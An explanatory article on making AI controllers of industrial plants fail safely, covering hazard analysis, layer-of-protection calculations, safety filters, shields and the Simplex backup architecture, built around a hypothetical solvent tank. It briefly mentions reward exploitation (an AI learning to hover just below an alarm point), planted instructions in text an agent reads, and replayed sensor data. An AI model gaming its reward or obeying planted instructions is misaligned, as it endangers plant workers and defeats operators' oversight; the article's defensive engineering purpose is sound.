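# Testing AI that controls physical infrastructure, and making it fail safely

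## How AI is used to run physical systems, and what surrounds it

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that monitor and operate physical equipment. It runs power grids, refineries, railways, waterworks and the heating of large buildings. For decades, most OT software followed rules that engineers wrote. Owners have begun to add learned components, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. A few are also trying out AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. When this kind of software makes a mistake, it can open a valve or release a brake, and people may find out only after the equipment has moved.

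An AI is usually added to a plant that already has controllers, alarms, operators and shut-off devices, and the plant's safety depends on them as well as on the AI.

### The control loop and the layers around it

The basic unit is the control loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes it in terms that most of the field shares. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value the property should have, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. For example, if a thermometer reads 18 degrees and the dial is set to 20, the thermostat turns on the boiler, and a few minutes later the thermometer reads 19. This is a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next command.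 A garden sprinkler on a timer is an open loop, so it waters the lawn even when it is raining. In manual mode, a person controls the system entirely.

Control loops can be nested, so that one loop's output is the setpoint of the loop beneath it. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. At the lowest level, each local controller runs one machine or site. Above them, a supervisory system collects readings from many places and sends new setpoints down. In NIST's railway example, the supervisory system polls each section of line for the state of its trains, signals and power supply, and can itself stop a train before it reaches a flooded stretch. Human operators monitor these systems on screens and can change setpoints or adjust the controllers.

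When a disturbance is too much for the ordinary controls, an alarm alerts the operator, who has to correct the problem before the safety instrumented system acts, according to ISA (2018), the professional society of automation engineers. The safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers. It brings equipment to a safe state when a physical limit is crossed, and does not optimise anything. For example, it shuts the feed if the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed number.

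Plants stack these layers so that an accident requires all of them to fail. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, credits an ordinary control system with no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. An operator who has to respond to an alarm typically fails one time in ten. If the safety instrumented system behind the operator fails one time in a hundred, an accident would happen roughly once in 11,000 years.

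If a learned controller upsets the plant once a month, with the same operator and safety system, the expected interval between accidents falls to about 83 years. A company with a hundred such plants should then expect an accident most years. The AI can cause this without being connected to the safety system, because more frequent upsets call on that system more often. HSE therefore wants designers to count the failures of ordinary controls wherever these place extra demands on the protection behind them. The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. If several layers share a sensor or power supply, a single fault can defeat them all at once, which is called a common-cause failure, and the figure of 11,000 years is then of little use.

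### Three levels of authority

How much an AI can disturb a physical system depends first on what its output is connected to. At the lowest level of authority, it advises a person. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, has such a tool in its control room, called GridOptions. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion, meaning lines that would have to carry more than they safely can, and recommends ways to prevent it. The tool lays out evidence for and against several options, and the operator chooses among them (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*).

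Much of the AI in electricity companies stays at or below this level. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back more ambitious uses. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why.

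At the next level, the AI adjusts setpoints within limits, and conventional controllers operate the equipment to meet them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling plants of two commercial buildings, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies and published in 2022. The agent recommends which machines to switch on, as well as temperatures and other targets for the existing controllers to track. If the agent has no safe action available, control returns to the rule-based sequence that previously ran the plant. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a more recent, month-long trial in which a learned controller supervised a home's heating and cooling, with ordinary thermostat control underneath.

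Such trials are still uncommon in buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the studies they examined included a trial in a real building.

At the highest level, the AI commands actuators directly, as a driverless car's software does with the steering and brakes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how a learned controller at an ENEOS Materials plant switched to direct control after a period in which operators entered the settings it chose by hand.

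The three levels do not cover whether a person approves a command before it takes effect. Swissgrid (2026), the operator of the Swiss transmission grid, has an AI tool that decides how much control energy (reserve power that evens out supply and demand) the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. It started as a decision aid that sceptical control-room staff hardly used, and went into full operation between January and May 2025. Operators now check its results regularly but do not approve each order. The orders go to power stations that have their own controllers, so the tool has considerable autonomy but does not control turbine valves directly. An AI could also control a valve directly and need a person's approval for every command.

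### What changes when the controller is learned

Many industrial loops run on a formula with three adjustable numbers, the proportional-integral-derivative or PID controller:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here *u* is the command and *e* is the gap between setpoint and measurement. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer can compute what this controller will do for any history of readings and, with a decent model of the equipment, can also show whether the loop will settle or swing back and forth.

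A learned controller is also a function, *u* = π<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), but *x* may be dozens of readings or a camera image, and θ stands for thousands to billions of numbers that no engineer picked. In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, receives a score, and shifts θ towards whatever scored well. The designers write the score, for example energy consumed plus a penalty for uncomfortable rooms, but not the behaviour, so there is no complete specification to check the behaviour against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. It argues that good benchmark results for a model do not establish that the system around it stays within its limits, so engineers should seek assurance for the whole system.

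Unfamiliar conditions are the best-known problem. Developers usually train these agents in a simulator because trial and error in an occupied building is expensive, but every simulator leaves things out. A PID controller follows the same formula in situations its tuner never tried, whereas a neural network's output may not follow a regular pattern outside its training examples. If a cooling agent has encountered only mild summers, its record can't show whether it will respond sensibly to a heatwave. An agent can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. In a simulation by Silvestri and colleagues, a learned agent held a building's temperature as well as an idealised model-based controller did, but used 29% more energy.

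A model trained on last year's data slowly becomes less accurate as pumps wear, filters clog, and the factory changes its product, a problem called drift. Wear also puts a PID loop out of tune, but a technician can retune its three numbers in an afternoon, while a drifting network may need new data and more training. Retraining can change all of the network's parameters (θ) at once, so an update that fixes one fault may change how the network responds in situations where the old version passed its tests. Test results are therefore results for one version of the model, and some tests need repeating after every update.

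Safeguards can also cause a controller that keeps learning in service to learn something false. This happens when a lower layer overrides a command and the agent records the outcome as the effect of the command it had chosen. After the home-heating trial, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* recommended discarding data wherever the chosen and executed actions differ.

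### What language-model agents add

An agent built on a language model also works in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory, then repeats these steps until some condition ends the run. This resembles the loop of sensor, controller and actuator, but the inputs and possible outputs are different.

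Unlike a conventional controller, which accepts numbers of a known kind, an agent reads free text such as shift logs, maintenance requests and emails. This text can be ambiguous or contain instructions that an outsider has planted. The agent can also use tools to query databases, run simulations and, if its owners allow it, issue control actions. It can combine these tools in sequences that nobody foresaw, and checking each command separately may miss the harm. For example, closing either of two valves might be routine, but closing both might leave a pump running against a blocked pipe. Al-Refai and colleagues add that errors can accumulate from one step to the next, and that some actions have irreversible effects.

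Language models can also give different answers to the same request, because developers usually build some randomness into them, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes. One passed test is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a PID loop.

Several grid projects keep such agents in an advisory role. Argonne National Laboratory built its GridMind assistant so that every numerical result comes from established engineering tools and passes a check before the user sees it. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, from the state grid operator California ISO, describes a pilot in which a language model helps staff process requests for planned maintenance. GridCompanion, a German assistant, helps control-room staff with their analyses and does not intervene in the grid (VDE, 2026).

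### The safeguards, and where each one sits

A wraparound control is any safeguard outside the AI that limits, checks, replaces or stops it without relying on the AI to behave well. The instructor's brake pedal in a driving-school car works the same way, because the instructor can stop the car whatever the pupil does. A fallback is the controller, procedure or person that takes over when the AI is stopped or distrusted. When traffic lights fail, the fallback is a police officer directing traffic, or the right-of-way rules if no officer comes.

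A safe state is one the equipment can stay in for as long as the situation requires without causing harm. A gas cooker with its valve shut is in a safe state, and so is a stationary car in a car park, but not one on a level crossing.

A fail-safe system stops harmlessly after a fault. In a lift, electricity holds the brake open, so if the power fails, springs clamp it shut and the cabin stays put, possibly with someone inside. A fail-operational system keeps running, perhaps with reduced function. Car brakes have two hydraulic circuits so that if one leaks, the other can still stop the car, over a longer distance. Equipment needs to be fail-operational if stopping it would cause damage, and this costs more to provide. Protection that only removes power needs little to work, whereas emergency cooling needs pumps, water and electricity. HSE warns that such active measures are especially exposed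 to common-cause failures.

For an AI that sets the speed of a pump, the safeguards are arranged roughly as follows. The AI's command first goes through a safety filter, a program that changes an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. It then reaches a switch that selects either the AI or a simple, verified backup controller. A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and sets the switch according to whether the AI may stay in command; Zheng and colleagues place a layer of this type around the learned controllers they discuss. The selected setpoint goes to the pump's local controller, which has its own upper and lower limits. An interlock between the local controller and the pump's motor blocks any action that would be dangerous at that moment, such as starting the pump while its outlet is shut. Operators follow the process through screens and alarms, and can put the loop into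 manual. The safety instrumented system is separate from this chain. It has its own pressure sensor and breaker, and it cuts the motor's power if the pressure goes too high, regardless of any command the motor has received.

Real installations differ in the order of these parts and often lack some of them. An AI that commands the motor directly bypasses the local controller and the limits an engineer set there. Safety instrumented systems traditionally had no connection to the rest of the controls, but NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. In such a plant, someone has to check whether commands from the AI or an intruder can reach the safety system that is supposed to stop them.

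## Working out what the AI could do wrong and how much authority to give it

An engineer who wants to have an AI control a valve must decide which safeguards the valve needs and how reliable each one must be. Those decisions depend on what the AI could do wrong, how often, and how bad the result would be. In a hypothetical plant, an AI opens and closes the inlet valve on a tank of solvent, and a pump at the bottom drains the tank. If the AI lets in too much solvent, the tank overflows.

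### Going through the commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) divides STPA into four stages.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which for the tank are an injury, solvent in the ground and lost production. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. "Level above the rim" is a hazard. "Level sensor stuck" is a cause, and analysts look for causes later. "Tank full" is not a hazard if the plant needs full tanks to do its work.

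Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows the commands each controller can give and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or a language-model agent. The tank's AI has two commands, "open" and "close". For a language-model agent, the list of commands has to include every tool it can call and every setting it can change. If nobody can finish that list, the agent probably has too many tools.

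In the third stage, the analysts ask of each command when it would be unsafe.

| | "Close the inlet" is unsafe if | "Open the inlet" is unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | the level is near the rim and solvent is still coming in | the level is so low that the drain pump is about to run dry |
| Given | the supply pump is running and has nowhere else to send the solvent | the tank is nearly full, or someone is working inside it |
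| Too early or too late | the tank no longer has room for what flows in while the valve closes | a cleaning crew has not yet closed the drain |
| Too long or too short | the valve stops moving before it has shut fully | the valve stays open longer than the tank has room for |

Finally, they ask what could cause each unsafe command. The AI might close the inlet too late because the level reading froze, because its computer was overloaded, or because it was trained on a valve that closes in ten seconds, while this one takes forty. In the last case, the command is unsafe even though every component works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives this possibility as a reason to use STPA for AI. Each answer leads to a requirement, such as "the inlet must start to close before the level reaches 85%", which a separate device can enforce whatever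 happens inside the AI.

The fourth stage is the difficult one for learned components, because a neural network's parameters do not show why it would leave a valve open. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) used experiments instead in *RL-STPA*. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, divided its mission into phases, and looked for unsafe actions in each. For example, swerving when there is no obstacle is unsafe because the drone may not recover from the manoeuvre.

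They then flew the drone past a tree in rising wind. It succeeded on every flight in still air, on 95% of flights at 4.5 metres per second, on 55% at 9 and on 40% at 18. Even in still air it came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres its requirements allowed, which could not be seen from the success rate alone. The researchers judged the drone safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That looks generous, because the drone broke the distance limit even in still air and each scenario they plotted had only 20 flights. They acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every way a loss could occur.

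### What HAZOP and failure mode analysis add

Chemical companies have long used hazard and operability studies, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with physical quantities such as flow and pressure. "More flow" into the tank leads to an overflow, and "reverse flow" sends solvent back into the supply pipe. Because HAZOP starts from the liquid rather than the commands, it is good at finding problems that no command caused, such as rainwater entering through a vent. The results depend heavily on the team, and *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) adds that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field.

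An ordinary HAZOP of a learned controller can identify "more flow, because the AI misread the level" but get no further. The AI may have misread the level because its training data was badly labelled, which a piping diagram doesn't show. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the method at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the development level, the guide word "less" meant too little data, and the analysis traced poor accuracy to labelling mistakes and missing data.

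In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts record how each part of a system can fail, why, what would follow and what would prevent it. This works well for valves, which stick open, stick shut or leak. It is harder to apply to a learned component, which has no such short list of failures, because "gives a wrong output" covers everything from harmless errors to disastrous ones.

FMEA is also poorly suited to accidents in which no single part failed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the result is a wrong action with no obvious single cause. The paper proposes an FMEA for AI that also covers the tools, memory and permissions around the model.

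It would make sense to use HAZOP for the tank's pipes and vessel, FMEA for its sensors and valves, and STPA for the AI's commands. STPA needs a lot of expert labour, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points out, but the amount is manageable here because the AI has only two commands.

### The failures to look for

All three methods depend on the analysts' imagination, so a checklist helps. Most of the entries below also appear, worded differently, in lists by Pan and colleagues, by Al-Refai and colleagues, and by Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (*AI and Functional safety*, 2024). The tank examples are invented.

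| Failure | What it could look like at the tank |
|---|---|
| Wrong perception | Foam confuses the level sensor, and the AI acts on 60% when the tank is 85% full |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Two supply pumps run at once, which never happened in training |
| Drift | The valve wears and lets a little more solvent through each month |
| Reward exploitation | The score penalises alarms, so the AI learns to hold the level just below the alarm point, where one surge causes an overflow |
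| Late output | An overloaded computer delivers the "close" command twenty seconds late |
| Lost communications | The link drops while the valve is open, and the valve stays where it is |
| Manipulated input | An intruder replays yesterday's level readings |
| Bad update | The new version expects the level in metres, and the plant supplies it as a percentage |

Reward exploitation is easy to overlook because the AI is doing what its training rewarded, and its record may look excellent until the surge. Lost communications have little to do with AI, and an old remedy is a valve that springs shut when its signal disappears. Bad updates can also include changes to the software that supplies the AI's data, as Myklebust and colleagues point out, and the people who make those changes may not know that a learned component depends on that software.

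### Putting numbers on the tank

Once the analysts have a list of scenarios, they need to know whether the existing safeguards are enough. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) gives a rough answer by the same multiplication as in HSE's example: the frequency of the event that starts the trouble, times each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{start}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots$$

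In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) claim only that LOPA gives results of the right order of magnitude. Bridges and Dowell were among the method's originators.

Engineers group these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety instrumented systems. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a SIL 1 function that is needed only occasionally may fail once in every 10 to 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4.

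Suppose the AI would cause an overflow once every two years on average if nothing intervened. A simple backup controller fails to prevent 1 in 10 of these overflows. When the backup controller fails, a safety instrumented system is meant to shut a second valve, but it fails 1 time in 100.

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0005 \text{ overflows a year}$$

That is one overflow in 2,000 years, which is five times the company's target rate of 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years. With the same two layers, an ordinary controller that failed once in 100,000 hours, the best figure HSE allows, would just meet the target at about 0.00009 a year.

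The target depends on how bad an overflow would be, and analysts can misjudge that. Bridges and colleagues give the example of the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed. This led to a series of explosions and a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Most analysts would have predicted only a pool of burning petrol inside the retaining wall, and so would have accepted too lax a target.

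The company can close the gap in several ways:

| Design | Overflows the AI would cause per year | Backup fails | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.1 | none | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Less authority for the AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | none | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Another layer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| A better layer | 0.5 | 0.1 | none | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

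The company could give the AI less authority by fitting a mechanical stop that lets it open the valve only a third of the way. The tank would then fill slowly enough for many of the AI's mistakes to be harmless, but production would be slower. The stop has to prevent four out of five potential overflows. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its permissions as if it were an untrusted computer account. Like any wraparound control, the limit has to be outside the AI.

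An operator responding to a separate high-level alarm could be another layer of protection, with the usual failure rate of 1 in 10. But Bridges and colleagues do not allow the same work group to count twice in one scenario, so the operator doesn't count if the backup already relies on that shift. They also found that most companies they deal with never test how people respond to critical alarms, so the 1 in 10 is a guess at those companies.

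**A better layer.** The safety instrumented system would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 500. That is within SIL 2, but ordering a SIL 2 system is not enough, because one that fails on 1 demand in 200 also qualifies and would leave the tank at 0.00025. Bridges and colleagues add that the usual calculation counts only instrument failures and leaves out people forgetting to switch the system back on after maintenance. A 1% chance that someone has left it bypassed is by itself five times the 1-in-500 limit.

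An analyst could more easily meet the target exactly on paper by assuming that someone is near the tank only a fifth of the time and multiplying 0.0005 by 0.2. Bridges and colleagues often see this and call it "cooking" the numbers. It would be wrong here because the target is for overflows, not injuries.

Reducing the AI's authority looks like the best place to start, because a mechanical stop is always in place. The other two options depend on a person or a device working when needed, which is rarely.

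### How far to trust the result

The failure rate of 0.5 a year is the least certain number in the calculation. LOPA's originators complain that companies take failure rates from handbooks without checking them against their own equipment. No handbook covers a new learned controller, so its rate has to come from tests and supervised operation, and a short trial gives only weak evidence about rare failures. If the true rate is 5 a year, the original design overflows 0.005 times a year, which is fifty times the target. Pan and colleagues add that changes to the model, its data or its tools can make this evidence out of date.

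The layers must fail independently of the event that started the trouble, as well as of each other, according to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025). This is harder to achieve with learned components. Suppose the AI mostly fails in storms, when the inflow doubles, and the backup controller also struggles then and fails half the time. The result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, even though the backup's average failure rate of 1 in 10 may be accurate. A second copy of the same model is an even worse backup, because agents built on the same model often failed together in experiments cited by Pan and colleagues. An intruder who can reach both the control system and the safety system also breaks this independence, as *Cyber LOPA* (2020) explains. If the layers share a level sensor, the analyst needs a fault tree, which can model shared parts, according to AIChE's *Supporting LOPA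 with Fault Tree Analysis*.

### Whether an AI can count as a protection layer

The calculation gives the AI no credit for the thousands of times it closes the valve correctly, because in this scenario the AI causes the problem and so cannot also be an independent protection against it. A separate AI, such as a camera system that recognises solvent running down the wall of the tank and cuts off the supply, could be an independent protection, but engineers would still rarely give it credit.

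IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for safety functions at SIL 2 or above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). This is partly because of doubts about whether AI's behaviour is predictable and testable. Standards for railways, machinery and the process industry contain similar guidance.

Nobody knows how to derive the failure probability. For hardware, engineers can measure how often parts fail at random. Software does not wear out, so the standards prescribe development methods that become more rigorous with each higher SIL. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that this approach does not work for machine learning, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. A team could write and review the camera's training code impeccably but have no pictures of leaks at night in the training data.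 The camera might then miss every leak at night, so its failure rate would depend on when leaks happen as well as on the camera.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report, is more permissive. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that only affects how often the safety function has to act, like the AI on the tank's inlet valve. It allows for AI in either role if developers can supplement existing standards with methods that reduce the risk enough. It also describes models for which no adequate methods were known at the time of publication. Where reliable testing is difficult, it suggests, among other things, redesigning the system so that safety no longer depends on the model.

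People who want AI credited point out that it can detect dangers that conventional sensors cannot. A pressure switch, for example, cannot recognise a person walking towards a machine. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor that does this and stops the machine, with certification to SIL 1, which is below the level at which IEC 61508 advises against AI. European law also allows safety functions based on machine learning, but the Machinery Regulation requires them to pass an outside examination, as DTI's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* explains. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor expects that engineers may some day have to defend not having used AI that would have prevented an accident.

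This is a good argument for installing the camera, but the company can do that without crediting it. Credit lets the company leave out another protection. If the company credits the camera as a layer that fails 1 time in 10, the original tank design comes to 0.00005 overflows a year, and the company can cancel the better safety system. If the camera then turns out to miss half of all leaks, the real figure is 0.00025, well over the target. If the company had instead bought the better safety system and installed the same camera without credit, the figure would still be 0.00005. The case for credit is therefore better where no conventional device can do the job, as with the person walking towards the machine, than at a tank where a float switch would work.

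## Limiting the AI's commands and switching to a backup controller

The mechanical stop on the tank's inlet valve is one of the crudest limits an engineer can put on an AI. It needs no power or sensor readings, but it restricts the AI as much when the tank is nearly empty as when it is nearly full. Software limits can vary with the tank's level, so they can give the AI more freedom where a mistake would do no harm. But they rely on sensors, code and a model of the tank, any of which can be wrong.

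### Clamps, rate limits, interlocks and timeouts

Suppose the AI can now set the inlet to any opening from 0 to 100%. A clamp replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. If the range ends at 30% and the AI commands 80%, the valve opens to 30%. A rate limit caps how fast the command can change, for example at ten percentage points a minute. On this tank, it should apply only to opening. If it also applied to closing, a fully open valve would take ten minutes to shut, and the level could rise another half a metre while it did.

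An interlock can keep the inlet shut while the tank's manhole is open. A timeout closes the inlet if the valve's controller has received nothing from the AI for ten seconds. This covers a crashed computer or a cut cable, but not a program that is stuck and keeps sending its last command on schedule. Each command should therefore include the time of the level reading it is based on, so that the valve's controller can reject commands based on old data.

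An engineer can check these limits completely, because each takes only a few lines of code and none depends on how the AI works. But the same limit can be too strict in one situation and too loose in another. A 30% clamp slows production unnecessarily when the level is 3 metres, and still allows an overflow at 9.9 metres.

### Safety filters

To find the nearest safe command, a safety filter has to know which commands are safe in the current state. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the system is within its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank, *h* can be 9.47 minus the level in metres. (The tank overflows at 10 metres. The other 0.53 metres is a margin for sensor errors and delays, calculated below.) The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

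$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The distance to the limit may shrink, but only by a certain fraction per minute, so the level has to rise more and more slowly as it nears the limit.

When the level is 8.97 metres, *h* is 0.50. With α at 0.1 per minute, the level may rise by at most 0.05 metres a minute. If the AI's command would raise it by 0.10 metres a minute, the filter halves the valve opening (assuming the drain is shut and the flow is proportional to the opening). If the AI keeps commanding a fully open valve, after ten minutes the level is about 9.29 metres and may rise by less than 0.02 metres a minute. In theory, the level never reaches 9.47 metres.

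Below 8.47 metres this filter does nothing, because even a fully open valve satisfies the condition. That is close to the 85% mark at which, according to the hazard analysis, the inlet should start closing. A larger α would let the AI fill the tank at full speed for longer, but it would then have to reduce the flow more sharply. With α at 1 per minute, the filter would not act until 9.37 metres, one minute from the limit, which leaves little margin for a valve that takes forty seconds to close.

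When a machine has several actuators, the nearest safe command is the solution of a small optimisation problem, which a computer solves in every control cycle:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{AI}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some simple systems the safety filter's solution is a clamp. For the tank, for example, the filter amounts to a clamp whose upper limit falls as the level rises.

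Mousavi and colleagues focus mainly on cases where the problem has no solution because the actuators cannot meet the safety condition. Suppose rainwater gets in through the vent and raises the level to 9.57 metres. Then *h* is −0.10, and the condition requires the level to fall by at least 0.01 metres a minute. If the drain pump is off, no position of the inlet valve can achieve that.

One way to keep the program running is to let it violate the condition with a penalty. The robot filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) does this, and its barrier function is a neural network that the paper evaluates by the robot's behavior, not by proof. Such a filter may work very well, but the condition is now a strong preference instead of a strict requirement. Anyone judging a product with a "barrier-function filter" should ask whether the condition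 is ever relaxed, and what the machine does when no command satisfies it.

### Shielding

Reinforcement learning especially needs limits because its trial and error can include dangerous commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a safeguard called a shield, which works both during and after training. Engineers compute this program in advance from a set of safety rules and a rough model of the equipment. Shields suit an AI that picks from a list of actions, such as "open" and "close", while barrier functions suit commands that vary continuously.

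Their example is also a tank, which holds 100 litres of hot water and must never overflow or run dry. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The method treats this as a game against the environment, which can set the worst possible flows at every step. It finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rules indefinitely, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

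The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres, so opening at 94 could fill the tank. A rule that checked only the present level would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, and a second later it could not close the valve, which has to stay open for two more seconds.

A shield can either give the AI a list of permitted actions or replace unsafe actions after the AI chooses them. The second arrangement also works with an AI that has finished training. If the AI is still learning, the designers have to decide what it should learn from an action that the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalising the action or crediting it with the outcome of the replacement. With either method, the AI may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. A third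 option, recommended in the home-heating trial, is to discard the data from replaced actions.

Newer tools have made shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a shield that calculates the risk of each action and hides actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. In a small simulated world with lava, agents trained behind the shield earned high rewards early and rarely touched the lava. An agent without a shield also scored reasonably well, but it kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

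A shield's performance depends on how far ahead it looks. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) put a shield around a learned controller for a simulated power grid. Before each action, the shield simulates the next time step. If a line would be overloaded, the shield searches a short list of alternatives for one that changes as little as possible. The grid kept running for an average of 188 of 200 time steps with the shield and 164 without it.

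A controller that chose actions at random behind a shield lasted only 102 steps. This seems to conflict with Malik's description of the limits as holding regardless of how good the AI is. Each step was probably acceptable by itself, but the grid drifted into a state from which no listed action could recover it. The shield for the hot-water tank rules out such states in advance, but they are much harder to compute for a power grid.

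### The Simplex architecture

Whereas a filter corrects individual commands and leaves the AI in charge, the Simplex architecture switches control from the AI to a backup controller. Engineers devised it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and it has since spread to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). Zheng and colleagues want to use it for systems that contain language models, because formal verification is hard to scale to such large models.

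It requires two controllers. One is the AI, which performs well but which nobody has verified. The other is a backup that is simple enough to verify, and at the tank it just closes the inlet. (Whether "closed" is the right state to fall back to is a separate question, which depends on the plant.)

The engineers then calculate the backup's recoverable region, meaning all the states from which it can bring the equipment back without crossing a limit. While the AI is in control, a monitor predicts in each cycle the state its latest command would lead to. If that state is inside the region, the monitor lets the command through, because the backup could still recover from there. If it is outside, the monitor discards the command and switches to the backup. The backup stays in control until the state is well inside the region, and then the AI may resume.

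The monitor only has to check whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe, not whether the AI's decision was good or even reasonable.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two working examples in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In the first, a neural network with 769 parameters balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, and the backup is a conventional controller. The researchers approximated the recoverable region with a formula that turns the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region. The backup takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. After a strong push, the network began to lose control of the pendulum, the backup recovered it, and the network resumed control.

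The monitor also switches to the backup if the network's output is late. This precaution was worth having because the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

Nesti and colleagues' monitor checked the pendulum's current state but not its predicted state, so in principle a single bad command could have pushed the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor detected a problem. Processor time was limited, and their formula covered only part of the true recoverable region, which gave them a margin. Omitting the prediction never caused a failure in their experiments, but they advise other designers to take this risk into account.

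Their second example is a wheeled robot that drives down a corridor. As it approaches an obstacle, the backup caps its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and finally stops it. After a stop, a person has to approve the restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the robot, the backup triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, but the caps limited the robot's speed, so it still finished the course without a collision.

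Both examples run the AI and its backup on one chip, in separate compartments that cannot interfere with each other's memory. This saves space and power, but both would stop if the chip failed. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues more generally that separating the controllers does not prove they are independent. Engineers still have to examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing, and show that the monitor detects problems early enough for the backup to handle them.

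### Setting the tank's thresholds

Calculating what counts as "early enough" for the solvent tank takes only subtraction. The tank overflows at 10 metres, and the level rises by at most 0.10 metres a minute. The backup controller and the emergency system each have their own level sensor, which can be wrong by up to 0.10 metres in either direction.

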